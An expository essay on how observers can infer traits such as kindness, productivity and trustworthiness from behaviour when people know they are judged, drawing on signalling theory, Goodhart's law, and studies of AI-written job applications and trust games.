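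An experiment that puts people on their guard can distinguish between these explanations. Young, Slepian and Sacco (2015) made some participants concerned about protecting themselves. These participants told genuine smiles from false ones more accurately than a control group did, and were also better at distinguishing faces that other people had rated as trustworthy from faces rated as untrustworthy. The smiles are a better test of accuracy because each one was either genuine or false. The result for faces shows only closer agreement with other people's impressions, since a trustworthy-looking face may belong to a dishonest person.

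## When people know how they will be judged

A manager who wants kind staff may ignore how applicants treat her and instead ask the receptionist how they behaved in the waiting room. This will work until applicants hear about it and all start being charming to the receptionist. If people are likely to find out how an observer judges them, the observer has to work out how they will respond, and whether people with the trait will respond differently from everyone else.

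### An act that costs people without the trait more

The economist Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), explained how employers could learn from applicants' education who is productive, even if the education taught nothing useful. In his example, some applicants do work worth 1 to an employer and the others do work worth 2. The burden of getting an amount of education y, counting money, time and strain, is y for the less productive applicants and only y/2 for the more productive ones.

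Suppose an employer pays 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75, or 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer then finds, as he expected, that every educated recruit does work worth 2 and every other recruit does work worth 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would have the same result, but everyone would meet a lower one and nobody would meet a higher one.

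All the applicants want the higher wage, and the educated ones studied only to get it. Their education is still perfect evidence of productivity, because less productive applicants find studying harder and decide the wage isn't worth it. A family looking for someone to sit with a confused grandfather could use the same method by asking applicants to spend a few unpaid afternoons with him. If unkind people find the afternoons twice as tiresome as kind people do, the family can set the number of afternoons so that only kind applicants think the job is worth it.

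The method fails if education costs everyone the same, because no requirement then separates the two groups. Meeting the requirement raises anyone's pay by 1, so if each unit of education costs every applicant 1, they will all meet a requirement of 0.8 units and none of them will meet one of 1.2. If everybody meets the requirement and half the applicants belong to each group, the employer pays 2 for work that is worth 1.5 on average, which he can't keep doing. A small difference in cost helps only an employer who knows the costs precisely. If more productive applicants pay 90% of what the others pay, the requirement has to be between 1 and 1.11. A warm greeting also involves only a small difference, because the extra effort it takes an unfriendly person is tiny compared with the value of a job.

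In Spence's model, education remains evidence of productivity when the stakes rise, as long as the employer raises the requirement. If educated applicants earned 3 more than the others instead of 1 more, everyone would meet a requirement of 1.5, but only the more productive would meet a requirement of 4.

If half the applicants belong to each group and employers ignore education, everyone earns 1.5. If employers instead require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, they can tell the groups apart, but the less productive applicants get 1 and the more productive end up with 1.25 after the cost of their education. Spence points out that all of them would be better off without the signal.

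### Natural action and gaming ability

The behaviour can also be easier for some people for reasons unrelated to the trait. An unemployed applicant can spare an afternoon for the grandfather more easily than a kinder applicant with two jobs. If the family don't know how much free time each applicant has, they can't tell whether someone visits often because he is kind or because he has the time.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what he would do if nobody's judgement depended on it. His gaming ability is how readily he changes his behaviour to be judged better, whether because he is skilled at it, has time for it or has few scruples. An observer who sees only one action can't work out both.

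Suppose Anna would naturally talk to a newcomer for 8 minutes and Ben for 5. When the newcomer has a small favour to offer, Anna adds 1 minute and Ben adds 4, so they both talk for 9. When the favour is twice as large, they add twice as much, so Anna talks for 10 minutes and Ben for 13. An observer who assumes that whoever talks longer is friendlier is right when the newcomer has no favour to offer, can't choose between them when the favour is small, and is wrong when it is larger.

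Frankel and Kartik show that, quite generally, as the stakes rise or the behaviour becomes easier to change, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. The length of Ben's conversation then becomes poor evidence of how he behaves when he has nothing to gain.

The problem arises because people differ in how well they can game the measure. If everyone added 4 minutes, the observer could subtract 4 and rank people correctly. But people don't always respond equally, as the Mannheim chocolate experiment showed.

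An extra observer can therefore reduce how much existing observers learn. Suppose a trainer has a good idea of which trainees are helpful because only she sees how they treat one another. If the promotions committee starts reading her notes, the trainees have more to gain from looking helpful, and those who are best at looking helpful will change their behaviour most. The trainer then learns less about who is helpful, even though she watches them just as closely.

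### Rewards and publicity for good deeds

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) found a similar problem with generosity. In their model, how much someone gives or helps depends on how much he cares about the cause, wants any reward on offer, and wants to look generous and not greedy. Observers see what he does, which reflects the sum of these motives.

Suppose everyone cares equally about appearances, and that generosity and the desire for money are unrelated. If someone does more than average, his total motivation must be above average. The share of that excess which observers should put down to generosity is

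1 ÷ (1 + y²s²)

where y is the rate of reward and s is how widely people vary in their desire for money compared with their generosity. If they vary equally in both, s is 1. With no reward, observers should put the whole excess down to generosity. With a reward rate of 1 they should put down half of it, and with a rate of 2 only a fifth.

A reward can even reduce the number of people who do a good deed, because it makes the deed a less convincing sign of generosity. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson in which 238 people were invited to join a blood donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. With a payment of about $7, the women's figure fell to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, not a significant change. When participants could pass the payment on to a cancer charity, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed.

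The theory fits these results if women care more than men about being seen, or seeing themselves, as compassionate. Bénabou and Tirole assume they do, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also recorded only who agreed to give blood, not what anyone concluded about them.

Publicity has a similar effect when people differ in how much they want to look generous. It gives everyone more reason to do good deeds, but it also makes each deed weaker evidence of generosity, because observers have more reason to think the person did it for show. In one version of the model, once publicity is intense, making it eight times greater only doubles the extra good deeds it produces. Observers then give each deed a quarter of the weight they gave it before.

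According to Bénabou and Tirole, anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, and people widely consider them the most admirable. An anonymous donor can't have been hoping for public praise, so anyone who learns who the donor was has better evidence of generosity than a public gift would provide, unless the donor revealed the secret on purpose.

### How much weight to give the behaviour

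In the models so far, people respond to how someone will judge them. The judge can also choose her method with their response in mind. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) ask how much weight she should then give to their behaviour.

Suppose a manager wants to give trainees responsibility according to how helpful they naturally are, and judges this by how much they help their colleagues. The trainees want responsibility and know how she will decide. Frankel and Kartik describe a trainee's behaviour as

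x = η + mβγ

Here x is how much the trainee helps, η (eta) is his natural action, γ (gamma) is his gaming ability, and m is how easily trainees in general can change the behaviour, or how much they stand to gain. Each trainee's figures are measured from the average, since the manager can subtract any increase they all share. She estimates each trainee's natural helpfulness as βx, where β (beta) is the weight she puts on x. She ignores what trainees do if β is 0 and takes it at face value if β is 1.

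Take a simple case where m is 1, natural helpfulness and gaming ability are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error of the manager's estimates is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The (1 − β)² term is the error from giving too little weight to natural differences between trainees. The β⁴ term is the error from gaming. It grows quickly with β because a higher weight both makes trainees exaggerate more and makes the manager count more of the exaggeration.

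Once the manager uses the trainees' behaviour to hand out responsibility, taking it at face value gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring it and treating every trainee as average. She may have had a good reason to trust it, because a trainee's behaviour showed his natural helpfulness exactly before anything depended on it.

Suppose the manager later finds out how helpful the trainees really are and adjusts the weight. When trainees respond to a weight of β, the weight that best fits their behaviour is 1 ÷ (1 + β²). After a year at 1, she finds that 0.5 would have fitted best. The next group of trainees know that she has lowered the weight to 0.5, so they exaggerate less, and now 0.8 fits best. In later years the best weight is 0.61, then 0.73, then 0.65, and it settles at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32. Economists call this a fixed point. The manager's weight fits the behaviour it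 produces, just as the beliefs of Spence's employer fit the applicants he hired.

She can reduce the error further, to 0.29, by announcing a weight of about 0.59 and sticking to it. The table divides the error into the part that would remain even if she used the behaviour as well as possible and the part she adds by choosing a different weight.

| Weight the manager uses | Error that remains at the best-fitting weight | Error from using a different weight | Total error | Best-fitting weight for the resulting behaviour |
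|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the behaviour) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (commits in advance) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 (keeps adjusting until it settles) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 (takes it at face value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A weight of 0.68 best fits the trainees' current behaviour, but gaming has made that behaviour less informative. If the manager lowers the weight to 0.65, trainees exaggerate less, and the error that remains at the best-fitting weight falls by 0.021. Her weight is then a little below the best fit, which adds only 0.004 to the error. She gains from lowering it further until it reaches 0.59, where another small cut would add as much error as it removes.

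The easier the behaviour is to change, the less useful it is as evidence. If trainees could change it five times as easily (m = 5), the weight would settle at 0.30, with an error of 0.70. Committing to a weight of 0.25 would reduce that error only to 0.66. If they could change it a fifth as easily, the weight would settle at 0.96, with an error of 0.04.

This advice is for a manager who wants to know how helpful trainees are when nothing depends on it. A hotel hiring a receptionist may care more about how charming applicants can be when they need to be. In the simple case, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the judge wants, she should give the behaviour a weight above the settled figure.

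### Keeping the promise

Committing to 0.59 is hard to sustain because, once the trainees have acted, the manager can see that a weight of 0.74 would fit their behaviour better. Switching to it would reduce this year's error from 0.29 to 0.26, and the trainees could no longer respond by exaggerating more. But if they expect her to switch, they will exaggerate more from the start. A manager who always uses the best-fitting weight is back at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32.

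Judges who compete with one another have even less reason to hold back. As Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that relies less on credit scores than the data justify puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks. Borrowers will keep improving their scores for other lenders, so the bank's restraint doesn't make the scores more informative. Colleges that use the same admissions test are in a similar position. A large search engine has more to gain from restraint, because many websites adjust their pages specifically to suit it.

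People forming opinions of a mutual acquaintance are more like the banks. If one of them decides to be less impressed by charm, the acquaintance will still be charming to impress the others.

Frankel and Kartik get these results by considering only rules in which the estimate rises in a straight line with the behaviour, and by assuming that people adjust in exact proportion to the weight. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues that people who are trying to influence a decision don't respond so rationally. For example, they may fear losing something more than they want to gain it, or misjudge how likely their efforts are to succeed. Trainees who dread losing responsibility they already have might therefore exaggerate more than the model predicts.

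### When gaming ability goes with the trait

So far helpful and unhelpful trainees have been equally good at gaming. The table shows what happens in the simple case if helpfulness and skill at gaming are correlated.

| Correlation between natural helpfulness and gaming ability | Weight that settles | Error | Weight to commit to | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.529 | 0.56 | 0.430 |
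| 0 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.151 | 0.61 | 0.145 |

When the correlation is positive, the trainees who exaggerate most also tend to be the most helpful. The manager is then less likely to go wrong by rating them highly, and has little to gain from committing to a lower weight. Frankel and Kartik think a positive correlation is plausible for school tests, because pupils from richer families often have both better schooling and more help preparing for the test.

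With a negative correlation, the naturally unhelpful trainees tend to exaggerate most and partly catch up with the others. Frankel and Kartik's example is online sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. The party where only unfriendly guests wanted to seem friendly was similar, and there too the behaviour lost most of its value as evidence. The weight given to behaviour settles higher when the correlation is negative, even though the behaviour is less informative, because gaming has narrowed the differences between trainees and each remaining difference stands for a larger one in natural helpfulness.

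Committing to a lower weight helps most when the correlation is negative, because it discourages the people who would mislead the manager most. Frankel and Kartik show that in extreme cases the settled rule can be hardly better than ignoring the behaviour, while the best rule chosen in advance is almost perfect.

### Goodhart's law

The manager's problem is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone starts using it to control what happens. A later and better-known version, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* credits to Strathern (1997), says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that began making large numbers of tiny shoes because officials judged it by how many it produced.

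Goodhart's original version fits the manager's case well. Before she used helping to allocate responsibility, a trainee who helped one unit more than average was one unit more helpful by nature. Once she allocated responsibility as if helping still measured natural helpfulness, the same extra unit indicated only half a unit of it.

The popular version is too strong. At the settled weight, the manager's error is only about a third of what it would be if she ignored the trainees' behaviour. In Spence's example, every productive applicant targets education, yet it remains a perfect measure. How much a measure suffers depends on how easily people without the trait can do what is rewarded, and on how much people differ in their ability to game the measure.

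Some responses to a target also improve what the judge cares about. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines gaming as behaviour that makes people seem more eligible for a favourable decision than they are. By that definition, a borrower who pays off her debts to improve her credit score isn't gaming it if she has become a safer borrower. People who know the criteria can sometimes correct a judge's mistakes too. The paper concludes that organisations can usually reveal much about how they make decisions without encouraging gaming.

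Frankel and Kartik's main model leaves out this kind of improvement, because nothing the trainees do to impress the manager changes how helpful they naturally are. In real life, trainees who start helping one another to win responsibility may come to like helping, as Ben might come to enjoy greeting people. The manager could find out by checking whether they still help after she has assigned the responsibility.

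## Measured cases of behaviour losing its value as evidence

To find out whether a behaviour has lost value as evidence, researchers need to measure both the behaviour and the quality people infer from it, before and after something makes the behaviour easier or more rewarding. Few studies do this. The best data come from job applications, because language models such as ChatGPT suddenly made good applications easy to write.

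### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post one-off jobs such as building a website, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The economist Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers can get around 60 applications within a few minutes. Any further sign of who is good is therefore valuable. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs in *Making Talk Cheap*. The jobs were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and attracted 2.7 million applications.

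To measure how closely a proposal was tailored to its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it, scoring each 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description and understood its goal. The other four covered things a worker could reuse, such as clear English and relevant experience. They counted the tailoring questions double and scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. A proposal scored zero for tailoring if it was more than 96% the same as another by the same worker. In a check on a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

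Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, when prices averaged $149. Employers did not clearly pay more for qualities that a worker could reuse from one proposal to the next.

Tailoring seems to have been informative because it took time. The same worker wrote more tailored proposals when he spent longer on them, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Most proposals took less than two minutes, so even a little extra care was informative.

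| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the proposal, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more on the score | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| Rise in that chance when time spent doubles, at the same score | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

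The time workers spent on a proposal, a sign of care, predicted good work almost as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and they could no longer judge it well from how tailored the proposal was. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring.

The 0.3 in the table comes from 1,659 hired workers and is not statistically different from zero. The true figure could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to about half the earlier value. Employers were still willing to pay for tailoring after language models arrived. Galdin and Silbert's preferred estimate for that period is $15, although their summary says employers would pay a lot for tailoring before language models "but not after". If tailoring had stopped predicting good work by then, employers were still paying too much for it.

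Galdin and Silbert could compare results only for workers who were hired. A worker who got the job despite a careless proposal probably had some other strength, so tailoring may have predicted ability better among all applicants than among those hired. The firm that rejected applicants who were neither clever nor pleasant created the same kind of distortion.

### Estimating who would lose work

The records don't show how able each worker is, so Galdin and Silbert built a model to estimate the effect on hiring. As in Spence's model, abler workers find it easier to produce a good signal. The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT and inferred each worker's ability from his price and the time he spent on the proposal. By this estimate, the correlation between ability and the proposal's score was 0.55. The background information employers could see, such as a worker's reputation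 on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

They then calculated what would happen if written proposals became useless as signals and nothing else changed. Workers in the top fifth for ability would be hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to have higher costs, so they would also struggle to compete on price. Employers would lose little, because a 5% fall in wages would make up for hiring weaker workers.

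These percentages assume the signal is lost completely. Employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024, so the real changes in hiring may have been smaller. By design, the calculation also excludes other effects of language models, such as helping weaker programmers write better code.

### A button that writes the letter

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a tailored proposal. Employers couldn't tell who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines about 5.5 million applications from the three months before the launch and the five months after. It measures tailoring by how many words an application shares with the job description, giving more weight to unusual words.

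On average, about 6.5% of applications got a callback, meaning that the employer contacted the worker. Before the launch, one standard deviation more overlap was associated with a callback chance about 0.65 percentage points higher. After the launch, the difference was only about 0.32 points, a fall of 51%. The link between overlap and job offers fell by 79%. In a revised version dated November 2026, Cui and colleagues put the fall for callbacks at 52% and report that it was immediate and larger among experienced employers.

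These figures show how much employers relied on tailoring, not how well it predicted workers' ability. But employers had a reason to trust tailoring less, because the button helped weak writers most. Workers who had previously written the most tailored applications gained 27% less from the button than those who had written the least tailored ones.

In the paper's model, an application's quality is the sum of the worker's productivity, a boost if he used the button, and chance. Suppose productivity and chance each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before the button exists, an employer who sees a quality of 1 should attribute half of it to chance and estimate the worker's productivity at 0.5. Now suppose half of all workers use a button that adds 1. There is a 56% chance that this application had the boost, so the employer should subtract the expected boost of 0.56 from the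 quality before halving it, which gives an estimate of 0.22. A worker who wrote the same application without help gets the same estimate, so he is in the same position as Anna at the firm where warm greetings bring invitations to lunch.

In the study, workers used the button for about 17% of applications after its launch, and it raised overlap by 1.36 standard deviations. In the model, those figures weaken the link between applications and productivity by only about a fifth, much less than the measured fall in callbacks. Some workers were probably also using ChatGPT directly, and the button didn't help everybody equally, as it does in the model. Employers may also have become more suspicious than the button alone justified.

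As employers relied less on tailoring, they relied more on past reviews. A worker's review ranking became about 5% more predictive of a callback, though no more predictive of an offer. This may make it harder for new workers, who have few or no reviews, to get started.

Workers' editing of the drafts may still have carried some information. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, his chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about half the average offer rate for applications written with the button. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, longer work on AI-written proposals was associated with less tailoring. Editing may have added something that neither tailoring score captures, or workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them anyway. The two studies use the same website and overlapping periods, so they aren't independent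 confirmation of each other.

### Parts of a letter that held up better

A language model may make one part of a job application weaker evidence about the applicant while barely affecting another. In *Labor market signals*, a study accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. They gave a random group access to ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

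Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, with larger gains for weaker letters. The introduction and closing improved most clearly. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing, but neither improved significantly, even though students asked for help with motivation in about seven out of ten conversations with ChatGPT. The letters had 39% fewer language errors, but they also used longer words, which may be why recruiters found them no clearer.

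Students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to get an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that the tool mainly improved standard passages that recruiters don't rely on. If so, the applications would lose only part of their value as evidence, because the passage on motivation would still depend mostly on the student. But the study had so few students that it could have missed a moderate improvement in that passage. The students also used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than applicants have now.

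The experiment measured grades and interview prospects, not how well the students would have done the job. Using a model calibrated to their results, the researchers estimated that the wider effect on hiring would be a loss of up to 0.8% in the efficiency of matching people to jobs.

### When the tool helps able people most

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI writing tools can make job applications less or more informative, depending on which applicants gain most. Employers find applicants harder to tell apart if the tool lifts weak ones towards the level of strong ones, but they learn more if it lifts strong applicants much further and widens the gap.

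In their model, everyone puts in the same effort, so applications differ because of the writer's expertise, the boost from the tool and chance. Suppose each of these three has a standard deviation of 1, and chance is unrelated to the other two. Without the tool, an application explains half of the variation in expertise. With it, the share is

(1 + c)² ÷ (3 + 2c)

where c is the correlation between expertise and the boost. If the two are unrelated, the share falls from 50% to 33%. If novices tend to gain more and c is −0.5, it falls to 12.5%. If experts tend to gain more and c is 0.5, it rises to 56%. With these figures, applications become more informative only if c is above about 0.37. A slight advantage for experts isn't enough, because people of equal expertise also gain different amounts from the tool, which makes their applications harder to interpret.

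In an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill suggests that novices may often gain more from AI than experts because strong candidates already score near the maximum on many tests. Experts might gain more on a task that leaves them more room to improve.

The researchers tested their argument in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for a job or a business idea. Each wrote about a field they had experience in and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option to use it to improve the pitch. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew whether the writer had been allowed to use ChatGPT.

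The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. But the average squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.003, which could easily be chance. The judges had little accuracy to lose, since their average squared error was about 0.3 and answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Only 54% of the writers they thought at least 80% likely to be experts were experts, compared with 44% of those they thought least likely. Some of the change in the pitches may also have come from revision, because every writer used ChatGPT on a second draft.

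ChatGPT helped novices slightly more than experts overall, and novices also gained more among writers from English-speaking countries. Experts gained more among writers from other countries, and ChatGPT made the judges more accurate about this group on one of the two measures. The researchers suggest that people with weaker English need to know a field's vocabulary to get good results from ChatGPT. Banning ChatGPT to make applications more honest could therefore make it harder to spot good candidates from abroad.

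### Phone use in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya use records of people's phone use to decide who is a good risk. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes a field experiment there in which an app recorded how people used their phones, and their payments depended on what it recorded. When a formula rewarded a behaviour, such as making calls, people did more of it.

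The researchers measured these changes in phone use directly and used a model to estimate from them how hard each behaviour was to change. They then built formulas that allowed for people's attempts to raise their scores, and tested the formulas on participants who had a reason to do so. These formulas predicted people's characteristics better than ones fitted in the usual way to behaviour from before the payments. Phone use lost only part of its value as evidence, since it was still informative once the formula allowed for the incentive. This approach puts Frankel and Kartik's advice to the manager into practice.

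### Suggested replies and suspicion

The closest evidence on friendliness comes from chat programs that suggest replies a person can send with one tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people discuss a topic by text and randomly varied who could use suggested replies. People who used the suggestions wrote more positive messages, and their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

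The suggestions were assigned at random, so the people who got them were no friendlier on average than the others. The extra warmth in their messages therefore came from tapping the program's suggestions, and partners who took it as a sign of character were mistaken. The study measured what partners thought of each other, not how friendly they were in other settings, so it doesn't show how much information about friendliness the messages lost.

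Although using suggested replies improved a partner's ratings, people rated a partner less favourably the more they believed that partner was using them. But the experimenters didn't assign these suspicions at random. Some partners may have aroused suspicion by seeming distant, and their low ratings may have come partly from that distance.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues came closer to separating the two in a second experiment, with 401 recruiters. Some recruiters learned which applicants had used ChatGPT to write their cover letters, while others knew only that some had. This information made no difference to the average rating, but recruiters who had it gave better ratings to excellent letters written without ChatGPT and were more likely to want to interview the writers. Recruiters who had to guess which letters were written with ChatGPT did no better than chance, so an applicant who wrote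 an excellent letter unaided could not rely on them to recognise that.

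## Finding behaviour that still reveals the trait

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon wants to compare a perfectly just man with a perfectly unjust one. He says of the just man that they must first "deprive him of the seeming". If people think the man is just, they will give him honours and gifts, and nobody will know whether he acts justly for the sake of justice or for the rewards. Glaucon therefore imagines that everyone believes the man is thoroughly unjust all his life, and that they whip and torture him for it. If he still acts justly, he can't be doing it for the rewards.

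Glaucon's test is meant to show which of the two men is happier, but it would also be a good way to find out whether a man is just. It removes the usual ulterior motive and adds a strong reason to stop acting justly, so a just act in those conditions is even better evidence than money left at the museum when the jar is missing. Nobody could run the test on a colleague, but an observer can often find conduct that the person's reputation did little to influence.

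### What people did before it mattered

A wish for promotion can't explain any help Martin gave trainees before anyone knew about the job. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, point out that such conduct can be good evidence even when it requires little sacrifice. Unkind people won't bother with even a small kindness if they see nothing to gain from it.

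They tested this with 215 Oxford students. Each student divided £8 with a stranger, either keeping £7 and giving £1 or keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. In a second game, one player could trust another with money. The trusted player could then take £10 and leave the first £1, or take £6 and leave £5. Everyone played both roles.

Of the students who had divided the £8 generously, 80% were trustworthy in the second game, compared with 28% of the others. Overall, 40% were trustworthy, so a generous choice had a likelihood ratio of about 6.

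Most of the students didn't know about the second game when they divided the £8. One group did, and knew they could show their partner what they had chosen. In that group 32% were generous, compared with 20% of the rest, and 11% were generous but then took the £10, compared with 3% of the rest. So about two thirds of the generous students in the informed group were trustworthy, compared with more than eight in ten in the other groups. This difference is in the expected direction, but the drop in the correlation between generosity and trustworthiness was not statistically significant.

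An observer usually hears about past conduct from someone, often the person being judged. Gambetta and Przepiorka let some students tell their partners anything they liked about how they had divided the money. Of those who had been mean, 60% claimed to have been generous, and 78% of these liars then took the £10. Asking someone else who was there is safer.

Old behaviour can also mislead because the person has changed since, though *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* cites experiments in which people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. A more common problem is that somebody else was judging the person by that behaviour at the time. If Martin was hoping for a different promotion last year, his kindness to last year's trainees has the same weakness as evidence as his kindness now.

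### When nobody seems to be watching

Glaucon also tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon presents the argument, which he doesn't himself believe, that a just man with such a ring would behave no better. If that were true, unobserved conduct would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

The Oxford students' second game was a mild version of the ring. They played each partner only once, so a trustworthy player gave up £4 without any prospect of a better reputation. Four in ten were still trustworthy. The students therefore differed in how they behaved when reputation gave them no reason to be fair, although the experimenters could still see their choices and £4 is a much smaller temptation than a kingdom.

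A wish to look kind can't motivate an act that the person thinks nobody will ever hear about, but an observer can easily be wrong about what the person thinks. A man who picks up litter in an empty street may have noticed a neighbour at the window. He may also want to think of himself as considerate, but that motive is less of a problem because he will still have it the next time he is alone.

Secret observation also tends to stop working once people discover it. If an employee finds a hidden camera in the kitchen, she will probably behave as if there were one in every room, and her employer will learn less about her than before.

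### Acts that cost the observer's approval

If Ben's main aim is to be liked, his most informative actions are those that will make him less popular. Suppose a manager who is about to decide on his contract blames an absent colleague for a mistake, and Ben tells her she is being unfair. His wish to please her would have kept him quiet. If 30% of fair-minded people and 5% of others would speak up in his position, speaking up has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of his being fair-minded. Staying silent would be only weak evidence that he isn't, since 70% of fair-minded people would also say nothing.

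In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, six of the 38 students who had been mean and were free to lie about it admitted what they had done. At least three of the six then proved trustworthy, compared with five of the 23 who lied. Six people are too few to establish whether such admissions are a sign of trustworthiness. Partners trusted students who admitted being mean no more than students who said nothing.

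Some people speak up because they enjoy an argument, and would have contradicted the manager whether or not she was being unfair. Others lose one person's approval to win somebody else's. If the whole team was in the room and dislikes the manager, Ben may have gained more approval than he lost. People can also accept a small loss of approval to gain more later, as when a job applicant admits a minor weakness so that the employer will believe the rest of what he says. The observer should therefore ask who else was listening and whether Ben had much to lose.

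### Acts that are harder without the trait

Spence's applicants revealed their productivity through education because studying was harder for the less productive ones. The handicap principle in biology, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, is similar. The usual example is the peacock's tail. A large tail is heavy and conspicuous, so a weak bird would struggle to survive with one, which makes it evidence of strength. The principle works only if the tail burdens weak birds more than strong ones, relative to what each gains from it.

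That condition is easy to miss. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, dividing the £8 generously cost everyone £2.50. But being trusted in the second game was worth £8 to someone who planned to take the £10, and only £4 to someone who planned to share. If nobody trusts players who divide the £8 selfishly, an untrustworthy player gains money on average by being generous if that gives him more than about a 31% chance of being trusted. A trustworthy player needs more than about a 63% chance. In money alone, the generous choice was a better deal for untrustworthy players, but it was still good evidence of trustworthiness because few of them made it.

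Help that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of trustworthiness when some people have their own reasons to help. In the model in *Cooperating to show that you care*, one person can make a sacrifice to help another, who then decides whether to trust them. If only people with a stake in the other's welfare find helping worth the sacrifice, helping perfectly separates those who would honour the trust from those who would betray it.

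A behaviour can also be informative even if it is easy to do. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a game show in which contestants could gain by betraying a partner who cooperated. Contestants who started the laughter were more likely to cooperate. Laughing is no harder for a cheat than for anyone else, so the handicap principle doesn't explain this. Perhaps people laugh more readily when they want a deal that suits both sides. If so, laughter would probably lose its value as evidence once contestants heard about the finding.

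Judging people by what they sacrifice can be wasteful and unfair. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, a contribution earns trust because it requires a sacrifice, even if it helps nobody, and observers may demand it even from people with a legitimate excuse. If a firm judges commitment by late nights, its employees will stay late even when there is no work to do. The firm will also underrate the commitment of a father who has to collect his children at five.

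### Helping without asking the price

When a friend asks for help on Saturday, one person says yes at once and another first asks how long it will take. Agreeing at once is riskier for someone who would want to refuse a long job, so it may be evidence that the first person is more dependable.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested this idea. In one, people could look up the exact cost of helping before they decided. In the other, the researchers timed how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and these helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

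Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one of the tests with 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and did not find the effect (*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 2024).

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, had more success. About 1,300 people in Britain each received 10p and could spend some of it to help a player whom another player had cheated. They knew that helping would cost between nothing and 10p, and they could check the exact price before deciding. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to them, and they decided what share to give back.

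When the observer couldn't see whether they had checked, 78% checked, compared with 69% when the observer could see. Observers entrusted 63% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 61% to those who had, a difference that could easily be chance. Among observers who understood the rules well, the figures were 68% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. Helpers who hadn't checked gave back 49% of what they received, and those who had checked gave back 44%. That gap is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many helpers who checked were more generous than many who didn't.

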